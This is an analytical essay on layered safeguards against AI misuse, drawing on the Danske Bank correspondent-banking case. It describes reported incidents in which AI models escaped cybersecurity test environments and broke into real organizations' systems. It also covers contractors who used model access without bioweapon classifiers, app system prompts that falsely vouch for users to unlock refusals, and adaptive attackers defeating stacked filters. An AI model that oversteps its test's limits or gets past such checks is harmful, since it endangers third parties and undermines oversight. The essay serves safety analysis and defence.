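Being outside Danske seems to have helped Deutsche Bank's staff see the problem. They gave the branch the worst possible score in 2010, while Danske's own control departments were still sending its board generally comforting reports in 2013. Danske's head office had more to lose by looking closely, because in 2011 the branch earned 11 percent of the bank's profits with 0.5 percent of its assets. A correspondent bank also earned money from the branch, but presumably depended on it far less.

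Acting on the problem was harder, because a separate company still has business to protect. JPMorgan left while under an order from US regulators to improve its controls, and it also closed hundreds of other accounts. This suggests that a firm is more likely to refuse a profitable client when it expects to be held responsible for that client itself. But this evidence comes from comparing two banks that differed in many ways, and JPMorgan may have had less to lose by leaving.

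Rules that keep responsibility with the relying firm are meant to create that expectation everywhere, but the penalties for Deutsche Bank came too late to create it in this case. New York fined the bank $150 million in 2020, for failings that also involved the financier Jeffrey Epstein and another foreign bank. The Federal Reserve fined it another $46.2 million over the Danske relationship in 2023, nearly eight years after the accounts closed. The law firm Willkie (2020) reports that German prosecutors dropped their investigation for lack of evidence. Danske agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion, according to the Department of Justice.

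Dividing the work also let each firm describe its job narrowly. "Our role was to process payments for Danske Bank," a Deutsche Bank spokesman told Reuters (2018). That is a fair description of the service, but New York's rules also required Deutsche Bank to monitor its client.

This evidence comes from one scandal, which investigators studied because the checks had failed. They had no reason to look as closely at correspondents that dropped a dangerous client early, so the case shows how reliance between firms can go wrong but not how often it does. It also doesn't show that a single bank would have done better by running every check itself, since Danske owned the branch and its head office was deceived for longer than its correspondents were.

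Supervisors could get stronger evidence by sending harmless test payments, with planted warning signs, through chains of banks. They could tell some correspondents, chosen at random, that they would be held responsible for anything the first bank let through, and tell the others that only the first bank would be. If the correspondents told they were responsible caught more of the test payments, that would show responsibility changes behaviour. The results would also show how often a correspondent stops a payment that the customer's own bank should have stopped, a figure missing from every official account of Danske.

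## Who operates the safeguards against AI misuse

A request to an AI model can pass through several companies. The radio station WDBO reports that someone asked Claude, a model developed by Anthropic, for help making a virus more harmful. Suppose a man makes a similar request through a research app. The app's builder rents the model from a cloud platform, which gets it from the developer. If the answer is useful, the man still needs materials, perhaps including synthetic DNA from a company that makes it to order. Any of these businesses can refuse him, and the police can intervene if they learn of the plan.

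Arrangements vary, but a typical division of the work looks like this.

| Safeguard | Who runs it | What they can see | Where people use judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Developer | Training examples, but not future requests | Deciding what the model should refuse |
| Classifiers | Usually the developer | Requests and answers | Setting thresholds, reviewing flags |
| Account and identity checks | Whoever deals with the customer | Names, payments and past use | Admitting customers, banning accounts |
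| Platform controls | Cloud platform | Its business customers, but often not the people using their apps | Acting on complaints and suspicious use |
| App controls | App builder | Its own users and instructions | Choosing what the app may do |
| Order screening | DNA supplier | The ordered sequence and the buyer | Judging unclear matches |
| Investigation | Police | What companies report or the law lets police demand | Choosing which cases to pursue |

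The developer begins by training the model to refuse harmful requests. In a report under the EU's Digital Services Act, Anthropic says it combines a written set of principles, human feedback, and classifiers that examine prompts. A classifier is a separate program that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. Anthropic runs classifiers on both requests and answers, and people have to decide what score is high enough to block a request or an answer.

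Suppose 100 of 10 million requests are dangerous, and a classifier flags 95 of them along with one in every 1,000 harmless requests. Reviewers would get about 10,000 false alarms, more than 100 for each dangerous request flagged. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more dangerous requests through. Reviewers who rarely see a real threat may also come to expect the next flag to be false.

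Something similar happened when Anthropic trained its models. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged flawed training exercises, but human reviewers dismissed some of these flags as false positives, and the exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. The flags did not concern users' requests, but a reviewer of user requests could dismiss a correct flag in the same way.

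A plan spread over many harmless-looking messages may be visible only in an account's history. An AI developer can examine that history for its own customers, but if the customer is an app builder, thousands of people may share one account. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that it looks for child sexual abuse images on its "first-party services", the ones it runs itself. It sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such material, in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from matching uploads against known images, and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. When people use Claude through another company's app, the safeguards depend partly on what that company does.

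App builders also shape what the model does through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't normally see. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organization in the chain can add its own prompt but can see only its own contribution. A builder might tell the model that everyone using the app is a qualified scientist, without checking, and the model might then answer questions it would otherwise refuse. The developer may have some view of this because its classifiers can process the combined text, but that doesn't mean anyone has read the text or knows whether the builder's claim is true.

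The DNA supplier never sees the conversation. It can compare the ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who is buying, so it works from different information, as the code readers and testers did in Shryane's railway experiment. These checks don't help if the plan doesn't require ordering DNA, or if the buyer finds a supplier that doesn't screen.

Police usually depend on the companies. Anthropic says it handles legal requests for conversation content and other records, as well as emergency requests. Investigators can get only what a company has kept, and they have to know whom to ask about.

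### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model privately. The developer can't see these users' requests or ban them, and no classifier runs unless the user installs one. The published model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but users can weaken or remove those refusals by training it further.

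A cloud platform or app builder may still check requests to such a model, but the man has good reason to avoid using either. If he does, only the DNA supplier and the police are left to stop him, without any warning that the developer could otherwise have given them.

### What operators say about each other

Anthropic's terms for schools let customers use features from other companies, and Anthropic states that it "is not responsible for them". The clause limits Anthropic's liability but gives a school no reason to think the other company has checked anything.

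Elsewhere, Anthropic says it needs other organizations. When it introduced version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks, it referred to safeguards "that are difficult for one company to achieve alone". In a September report on misuse of its models, Anthropic (2026) warned that risks will grow "unless AI developers and society's defenders act to make them safer". It hoped the report would help other developers recognize similar patterns on their own platforms.

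These statements are requests for help from others. They don't cite anyone else's safeguard as a reason Claude is safe enough to release, or give a miss rate for one. A company can also come to rely on another's safeguard without recording that it does, as Anthropic did with the firms that supplied its contractors.

### Contractors with the filters off

Anthropic uses contractors to rate Claude's answers and to red-team the model by trying to make it misbehave. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the contractors' traffic. About 50,000 people had access without these classifiers, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes these disclosures, which Anthropic made in its August 2026 Risk Report.

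Outside vendors vetted these people. Anthropic concedes that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", apparently its label for less capable attackers. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of flagged messages, so nobody could review them later without going back to the raw transcripts. One setting had disabled both safeguards, which left the vendors' screening as the main protection.

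Anthropic did not consider the contractors' platforms as a source of risk in its Risk Report of February 2026, which was published while the filters were still off. The gap therefore seems to have been a latent condition rather than a deliberate decision to trust the vendors' screening. Anthropic has since raised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low".

To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, Anthropic ran another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, over everything people had typed during those months. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

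This is less reassuring about the red-teamers than about everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have given him what he needed. His dangerous requests would have looked like normal work. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 that outside red-teamers had produced, and ten of the 378 were malicious, staff would have had a 43 percent chance of reading none of the ten. They might not have recognized a malicious one even if they had read it. Anything that Sonnet 5 failed to flag would probably have gone unread too.

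Contractors at some vendors also exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which was available to them without its biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes, but the access had been open for several weeks.

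The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, viewed the disclosures fairly favourably, because he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal them all. The Next Web adds that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. We therefore can't tell whether other developers supervise their vendors better or have just disclosed less.

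### Research on responsibility in AI supply chains

Researchers were studying how companies divide responsibility for AI before these cases came to light. Widder and Nafus interviewed engineers for work published in 2023. As *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarizes their work, building AI from separate components can lead people to accept responsibility only for the part they control and overlook harm elsewhere. Also in 2023, Cobbe, Veale and Singh described "algorithmic supply chains", in which several organizations contribute to how a system works. *Position is Power* draws on the related idea of an "accountability horizon", which concerns how little of the chain each organization can see.

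*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a company may not know about the risks of an AI system it uses. A supplier may keep what it knows to itself, probably for commercial reasons. The supplier may not realize it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from how two suppliers' products interact, and so appear only when someone uses them together.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make it hard to trace a failure and each company can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists nine conditions under which, it argues, nobody can be held accountable for what an AI system does. One of them is a gap between organizations. This seems too strong as a general rule, since a law or contract can make one company answer for the whole result, as banking rules do when one bank relies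 on another's checks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* recommends a similar arrangement, in which the company using the system would keep the main responsibility, but regulators would also consider what each supplier contributed, knew and could have prevented.

The agreement between these works is weaker evidence than it looks. *No One to Blame* partly repeats Widder and Nafus's findings, since it cites them on both how responsibility is diluted within an organization and the gaps between organizations. Interviews can also show only how engineers describe their duties, not whether a safeguard misses more misuse when another company runs the next one.

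### One testing company, four developers

In 2026 Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI each disclosed that their models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests involving the same company, Irregular. These were failures to contain models during testing, not failures of misuse safeguards, and no outside user was trying to misuse a model. To measure what its models could do, Anthropic had run them without the usual classifiers and monitoring.

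Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that testing models with the company's own safeguards switched off "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Another company, Irregular, provided the environment that was supposed to contain the models, so Anthropic's tests were safe only if Irregular's containment worked.

Irregular set up the simulated networks and named the fictional companies that the models were told to attack. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Claude did have access, and Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew. The prompt would have been accurate in a sealed environment, and a prompt that put real systems off limits might have prevented the break-ins in an open one. The danger came from combining this prompt with an open environment,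 which is the third of the reasons in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*.

Neither company's account names anyone who tested the connection before the runs began. Anthropic lists careful validation of internet access among the measures that could have prevented the incidents, along with live monitoring and a more thorough review of the records by both companies. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one check the company normally makes, which is whether a fictional company shares its name with a real one. In this case, Irregular missed a little-known website with the same name. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the controls meant to isolate the tests had not been configured, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

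Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* puts its staff at about 35. Like nurses on a busy ward, its engineers may have had little time for a proper second check, though Irregular doesn't offer this as an excuse.

The developers described the fault differently. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and OpenAI also described a misunderstanding. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). These descriptions may all fit the same events, but Meta's omits its own part in checking the arrangement. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations with testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal testing standards.

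### How the fault came to light

The earliest of Anthropic's incidents happened in April, and nobody noticed it for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a different test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Office of Representative Casar complained that Anthropic's answers gave no indication that its own systems would ever have caught the problem. The two affected organizations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

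The incidents were hard to find because they were rare. Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Before the incidents, it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts. It doesn't give the sample size, but a random 1 percent sample would have had a 6 percent chance of including at least one of the six runs, and a random 10 percent sample a 47 percent chance. A monitor would then have had to distinguish the bad runs from the attacks that models were supposed to make in the test. Irregular says existing tools flag most of those intended attacks.

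After its review, Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told the other developers before the end of the month. Meta said it learned of its own case this way. Sharing a supplier had exposed all four developers to the same fault, but it also meant that the others could learn of it from one developer's review. The other correspondent banks serving Danske's Estonian branch got no such warning when JPMorgan left.

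The public waited longer, until September, when Google confirmed its case seven weeks after Anthropic's disclosure. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said it didn't need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. Its Gemini model had stopped each time after detecting that it had reached a real company. Stopping presumably limited the damage, but Gemini had already got in. Developers also can't count on models to stop, since only one of Anthropic's three did so when it detected that its target was real.

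Irregular argues that the disclosures all concern one underlying issue and are "not materially separate incidents". Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, agrees that the pattern was largely one problem at one supplier. This is mostly right, but Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, while Anthropic says its three incidents each involved a different one. The Record notes that Irregular gave no total count, and it interviewed a computer scientist who thought the company's account contained "a lot of marketing spin".

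The four disclosures therefore amount to roughly one piece of evidence about how often testing companies leave a connection open. They are stronger evidence about whether developers check their testers' work, because four developers could have found the open connection and none did until Anthropic's review in July. But like the NTSB's accident reports, the disclosures leave out faults that somebody caught in time, so they can't show how often these checks fail.

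### Who verifies the next test

Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A month later it admitted to "largely relying on a single layer of defense", which was the setup of the test environment. By then it also blamed its models' behaviour, including their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

It has since asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new practices. Tests should run without internet access by default, and someone should verify this before each test. A monitor should watch the model throughout and end the test if the model goes out of bounds. Prompts should state what the model may not do ("You should not access the internet") instead of making claims about its surroundings that could be false.

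These practices add several safeguards where there had been one, but they leave much of the checking to Irregular, the testing company. Irregular sets up the environment, looks for weaknesses in it and runs the monitor, so one misunderstanding about what Anthropic wants could affect all three. Anthropic has promised more rigorous assurance work with its vendors but hasn't given details. For a check to be independent, Anthropic's own staff would have to try to reach the internet from inside the test environment before Irregular told them whether they should be able to.

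## Whether the evidence on human checkers applies to AI safeguards

Anthropic depended on its vendors' screening and on Irregular's test networks, and neither was adequate. That doesn't show whether AI companies check less carefully because other companies are checking too. The evidence for such an effect comes from nurses, pilots and students in laboratories, and applying it to AI misuse requires an argument with five premises.

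1. Each operator of a safeguard believes that other layers exist.
2. Thorough checking is costly, and outsiders can't easily see how well an operator does it.
3. Operators therefore invest less in checking, or set looser thresholds, than they would alone.
4. Later layers hide the failures of earlier ones.
5. So the whole stack stops less misuse than the operators' miss rates suggest when multiplied.

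Premise 5, the conclusion, could be true even if premise 3 were false, because layers will miss the same requests if those requests are difficult for all of them, however hard everyone works.

### Premise 1: knowing about other layers

Operators of different safeguards almost certainly know about one another. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends "independent and overlapping layers" of defence, but says they are unlikely to be enough on their own. A later update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), says developers use several safeguards because each has limits. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers measures for model developers, companies that build on their models, and society more widely.

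But an operator can know about another layer without relying on it. Many of the layers in these documents belong to a single company, and in its public statements Anthropic asks other organizations for help but doesn't claim to rely on their safeguards. Interviews with software developers in *I Don't Use AI for Everything* (2024) provide slightly better evidence of reliance. Eleven developers thought that their company, not the individual engineer, should manage the risks of AI tools, and some looked to the AI provider. But they were mostly talking about privacy and data security, so this is weak evidence about misuse.

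A regulator could test the premise by asking each operator which outside safeguards its risk assessment relies on and what miss rate it assumes for each. Blank answers would be evidence against the premise but wouldn't settle the question, because an operator can rely on outside safeguards without recording it, as Anthropic did with its vendors.

### Premise 2: what checking costs and who can see it

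Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that an earlier version of the company's classifiers added 23 percent to computing costs and refused 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic, which limited its use. On 10 million ordinary requests, that would be 38,000 refusals. Customers notice a refusal at once, but not a dangerous request from somebody else that a classifier missed.

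The best objection, also drawn from the same paper, is that an operator has little reason to skimp on a check that costs almost nothing. The new system flags only 0.05 percent of traffic and costs a fortieth as much to run as an experimental version the team built along the way. However, this objection applies to software, and human reviewers are still expensive.

Even a customer who pays for a check can find its quality hard to judge. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) used several commercial language models as safety checkers. In 50 of 112 batches, one of the models answered with a different version from the one requested. In 36 of those 50, the only sign was a single field in the record of each call, which an operator might never read.

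To test how visible quality is to customers, independent testers could ask them to rank several operators from published information, then give each operator the same mixture of dangerous and harmless requests. If the rankings matched the test results, a careless operator would risk losing business, which would weaken premise 2.

### Premise 3: whether operators would do less

The best evidence that an AI company would do less when it relies on other safeguards is still the research on people, such as the Berlin monitors who checked a quarter less when they had a partner. But a company could also do less for a sensible reason. Suppose a stricter threshold would stop ten more dangerous requests a year and refuse 50,000 more harmless ones. A developer who believes later layers catch nine in ten dangerous requests would expect the stricter threshold to prevent only one dangerous answer a year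 instead of ten, which makes 50,000 annoyed customers harder to justify. This reasoning is sound if the later layers would catch nine in ten of these particular requests. However, these requests are hard for the classifier to recognize, so other layers may also do worse on them than usual.

Economists' models show how financial incentives could push companies in the same direction. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a provider rents its model to competing firms, and both sides can invest in safety. The model assumes that the provider faces no liability or damage to its reputation, so it invests because the firms will pay for a safer model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) has a general-purpose developer invest first and a specialist company adapt the result, with a legal minimum for safety that can apply to either of them. A weak rule could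 backfire, for example, if the developer knows the specialist must do some safety work and therefore leaves more of it to the specialist. Neither model measures what real companies do.

A classifier gives a request the same score whether or not another filter follows, and boredom doesn't reduce its accuracy after eight minutes, so much of what happened in Berlin can't happen to a classifier. But people choose the threshold, decide when to retrain the classifier and review what it flags. A nurse who checks less carefully affects one patient at a time, whereas a team that loosens a threshold affects every request until somebody changes it back. However, the team usually makes that decision deliberately and can record its reasons, so the decision is easier to question than a nurse's lapse in attention.

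Companies also risk their reputations. If a model helped someone cause a mass-casualty attack, news reports would name the developer whichever layer of safeguards had failed. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* excludes reputational damage by assumption, so it can't count as evidence that this risk doesn't motivate companies. Fear of disgrace should matter most to a famous developer and least to a small app builder that could close and reopen under another name. But even a developer that would bear the full loss gains less from an extra check if it believes others will probably prevent the loss anyway, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

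There seems to be no published experiment on this premise, although one would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could give safety staff the same test results and ask them to choose a threshold, after telling a random half that another company's filter comes next. They could do the same with reviewers and flagged conversations. A cloud platform that planned to add its own filter could introduce it for a random group of customers first, then compare how they and the remaining customers changed their own settings. This would be better evidence than answers in an exercise because it would measure real settings.

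### Premise 4: failures that stay hidden

A nurse who catches a pharmacist's mistake can call the pharmacy. But a DNA supplier that refuses a suspicious order probably doesn't know whether an AI model helped the buyer, or which one, so the model's developer doesn't learn that its classifier missed something.

Developers can look for their own failures, though, and some of their tools are better than anything a hospital ward has. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a hypothetical developer that keeps paying people to break its safeguards after launch. It re-estimates the risk as they find weaknesses, and has to fix the system or restrict access before the risk passes a set limit. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests software that warns an operator when conditions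 have changed for a classifier already in use. The best single monitor detected 46 of 49 changes, a second raised this to 48, and a third added nothing. The third had only one change left to find, so this is weak evidence about third monitors in general. Each extra monitor can also add false alarms.

These methods would weaken premise 4 wherever operators used them. They work best for developers with their own testers and less well for app builders without safety staff.

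Operators often can't see each other's results, which, like blinding, stops one operator's opinion from influencing another's. But usually nobody compares the results afterwards, as somebody would in a blinded check. The blinding is also incomplete, because an app builder who receives an answer can infer that the developer's classifiers let it through, much like a nurse who only sees doses that a colleague has already signed for. Operators also still know that the others exist, so blinding alone wouldn't stop them from loafing.

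A test would need the operators' consent. Testers could send planted requests through the whole chain and record which layer stopped each one. They could then weaken one layer without telling the staff who run the others, and measure how long it takes anyone to notice.

### Premise 5: research on combined safeguards

Most of the work that recommends layers of safeguards doesn't measure how they combine. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, says that each layer covers gaps in the others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much independence matters. If ten safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, all ten fail together one time in ten billion if they are independent, and one time in ten if they are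 perfectly correlated. The paper is about making AI systems behave well, not stopping people from misusing them, but the same arithmetic applies.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) applies this to a person and an AI assistant who look for hazards in a laboratory. If the person found 80 percent of the hazards, the assistant found 70 percent, and their errors were unrelated, together they would miss 6 percent. But the 80 percent is what the person finds alone. If working with the assistant doubled the person's miss rate, much as the circuit-board robot did, the two would miss 12 percent.

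Yang, of the University of Lancashire, measured joint misses directly. He took 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might attempt with software tools, such as deleting a database, and passed each one to several automated checkers. One checker was a list of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models that he asked to judge the action.

| Checkers | Both or all should miss if unrelated | Both or all missed |
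|---|---|---|
| Pattern list and one language model | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models from one company | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Three language models from one company | 0.2% | 4.6% |

The two models in the middle row each missed 10.5 percent of dangerous actions overall, but each missed 49 percent of the actions that the other missed. On THERP's scale for human operators, that rate is just short of high dependence. The third model caught 83 percent of dangerous actions overall but only three of the 29 that the first two both missed.

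Using another company's model helped less than using the pattern list. The three models together failed to block 32 actions. A fourth, from a different company, blocked 13 of those, while the pattern list blocked 28. These figures count an action as missed if a checker referred it to a human. If a referral counts as a catch, the fourth model does almost as well as the pattern list, catching 21 of 26 actions to the list's 22. But human reviewers would still have to judge the referred actions, and Yang had no data on whether they would judge them correctly.

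This is good evidence that AI safeguards can be strongly dependent even though software doesn't loaf or defer to seniors. It doesn't support premise 3, because nobody in the study could reduce their effort. Yang also found no link between the pattern list and the models, but failing to detect a link doesn't show that they were independent. On one set of unfamiliar cases, the list missed 53 percent.

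### Hard cases and shared origins

Yang couldn't determine why the models missed the same actions. Case difficulty explained between 32 and 62 percent of the excess shared misses, depending on the method. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that this problem is unavoidable, because how much agreement counts as excess depends on the choice of baseline. An operator can measure how much gets through without settling the cause, because the joint misses are the same either way. But the cause matters for reducing those misses, since blinding and feedback won't make a hard case easier.

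Models from separate companies may also share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. Overlapping training data is one likely reason. Forecasting differs a lot from spotting misuse, but the result is a reason not to assume that models from three companies provide three independent checks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) raises a similar concern about software that the same kind of model writes, protects and tests, and calls for a human expert to verify the results.

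The best-supported objection is that different layers inspect different things. Yang's pattern list supports it, and so do Cunningham and colleagues, who found that a small classifier reading the model's internal activity complemented a separate classifier reading the text. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, similarly recommends that machinery have barriers that measure different quantities or use different power sources. According to *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), account histories add another kind of evidence, provided the developer can tell which messages come from one person. A DNA supplier's screening should be even more independent of a classifier that reads conversations, because it checks sequences. Dependence is therefore most likely among layers that read the same text with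 similar models, which could include the developer's, the platform's and the app builder's.

Only one estimate here covers safeguards run by different kinds of organizations. In Forecasting Research's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. Together, the safeguards removed about nine tenths of the added risk. Two unrelated safeguards that each missed a third would have that effect, but so would one that missed a tenth and another that added nothing. The forecast doesn't show which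 the experts had in mind.

### An attacker who adapts

Yang used a fixed set of dangerous actions, but a determined attacker changes his requests until one works. He is looking for a request that every layer misses, so the misses he produces will coincide even if the layers' operators have no contact with one another. If a stack misses one request in 1,000, someone who could make 1,000 unrelated attempts would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through.

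Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, let an automated attacker adapt to seven safeguards around a small, older language model. One safeguard, a separate model trained to recognize harmful text, provided nearly all the protection. Without it, the other six together let through 57 percent of attacks. That was better than the 65 percent let through by the best of the six alone, but worse than the 47 percent expected from tests of each safeguard by itself. None of the four pairs they assembled did better than its stronger member alone.

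With all seven safeguards in place, 2 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 3 percent for the strongest safeguard alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The six extra safeguards also made the system much less useful, raising the share of harmless requests it refused from 26 percent to 83 percent. Even the strongest safeguard let through 19 percent of attacks by a second kind of attacker.

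Alotaibi and Ahmed found no pair of safeguards that was especially prone to failing together. Two runs of the same attack with no safeguard agreed about as closely as pairs of safeguards did, which again suggests that some harmful requests are easier to get answered. On a second small, older model, which refuses harmful requests more readily, the six weaker safeguards together let through 6.3 percent of attacks, compared with the 1.3 percent expected from separate tests. Newer models with better safeguards might do much better than either of these two. To test premise 5 properly, researchers would have to attack a chain that several real companies run, then compare the result with each company's separate miss rate.

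### Three layers that each miss one in ten

Suppose a dangerous request has to get past a developer's classifier, a cloud platform's filter and an app builder's filter, each of which would miss 10 percent of such requests if tested alone. If their misses are unrelated, 0.1 percent of these requests (10% × 10% × 10%) get past all three.

Under THERP's moderate level of dependence, each later layer misses 22.9 percent of the dangerous requests that earlier layers missed. Under high dependence, it misses 55 percent. Out of 10,000 dangerous requests, the stack would miss about 52 under moderate dependence and 303 under high dependence, compared with 10 if the layers were independent.

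These levels come from human-reliability practice, and nobody has shown that they fit AI companies, so the figures only illustrate the size of the effect. They may also overstate how much the third layer catches. In Yang's study, the third language model missed 90 percent of what the first two had missed. If the third layer here did the same, the layers would let through 5 percent under high dependence instead of 3 percent.

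Even so, a stack that misses 3 or 5 percent is better than one layer that misses 10 percent. Removing the platform's filter because it overlaps with the developer's would let more misuse through, unless the platform's filter had led the developer to become less careful.

The next table adds that possibility. In the first row, every operator works as well as it would alone. In the last row, each catches a quarter fewer dangerous requests, to match the drop in checking in Berlin.

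| Each operator's own miss rate | Unrelated | Moderate dependence | High dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| 15% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 7.2% |
| 32.5% | 3.4% | 5.8% | 14.3% |

If each operator's miss rate doubles from 10 to 20 percent, three independent layers let through eight times as much, and three highly dependent layers about two and a half times as much. A company that multiplied the old 10 percent miss rates from its three tests would expect to miss 0.1 percent, when the true figure might be 7.2 percent. Under high dependence, three layers do worse than one careful operator who misses 10 percent once each layer misses more than about 25 percent. That would be a large fall in performance, and no one has reported such a fall among AI companies.

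The calculation also requires that each layer can block a request by itself. Anthropic's newer system first runs a cheap classifier on everything, then passes only what it flags to a better one, which makes the decision. This saves money and avoids false alarms, but a harmful request gets through if either classifier misses it. If two unrelated classifiers each missed 10 percent of harmful requests, this system would miss 19 percent, while one in which either classifier could block a request alone would miss 1 percent. Someone counting layers in a diagram could easily mistake the second classifier for a backup. Cunningham and colleagues limit the misses by setting the first classifier to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

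### Matching remedies to the premises

Several remedies from hospitals, laboratories and banks could carry over, but they address different parts of the argument.

| Remedy | Premise | What it could mean for AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding | 5 | Reviewers judge a conversation before they see the classifier's score |
| Individual feedback | 3 | Each operator learns what it caught and missed, not just how the whole stack did |
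| Planted tests | 2 and 4 | Testers send known dangerous requests through the whole chain |
| Retained responsibility | 1 and 3 | An operator answers for what it lets through, even if a later layer should have stopped it |
| Targeted checks | 2 | Human reviewers concentrate on the few kinds of misuse that could do the most harm |

Individual feedback has the best experimental support, and it needs planted tests to supply the scores. For AI safeguards, the planted requests should look realistic, but a dangerous answer must never reach anyone who could use it. The requests should also change often, because if developers train their classifiers on old tests, scores will rise even if the classifiers haven't become better at anything new.

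Clymer and colleagues offer a practical way to score a set of safeguards without estimating how dependent they are on each other. Their testers attack refusal training and classifiers together, so the result already reflects any overlap between the two. They measure how long a person takes to get around these safeguards, and a separate team estimates how much time account bans would add. That last step still assumes that the two results can simply be combined. The method covers one developer, but a platform and an app builder could join the same exercise if their contracts allowed it.

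The evidence for retained responsibility is weaker, since the penalties for Deutsche Bank came too late to change what it did. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes that responsibility reflect how much control each company had, which is fair to a small app builder that can't inspect the model it rents. But if the law divides responsibility too finely, each company may decide that an expensive check isn't worth paying for, like the two auditors who split the damages. Penalties soon after a failed test would probably influence an operator more than a lawsuit after a disaster.

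Targeted checks make the other remedies more practical. They may also reduce dependence between checks if they use a different method, so it makes little sense for three companies to run similar classifiers on all traffic while none examines account histories. Yang's results suggest that operators should judge a new layer by what it catches that existing layers miss. Adding one set of patterns to his list cut its miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, but the added patterns caught nothing that a group of three language models had missed.

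### Sharing evidence and staying independent

Operators that don't share information can't warn one another. Online safety professionals interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) want companies to exchange warnings in real time, and say that hotlines, police and industry have long struggled to share data. *Magnet* (2026) argues for monitoring across AI providers, because a person might otherwise seek out the model worst at noticing a particular harm.

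But sharing can make operators more alike. Companies that train their classifiers on the same list of known attacks may all miss attacks that aren't on it.

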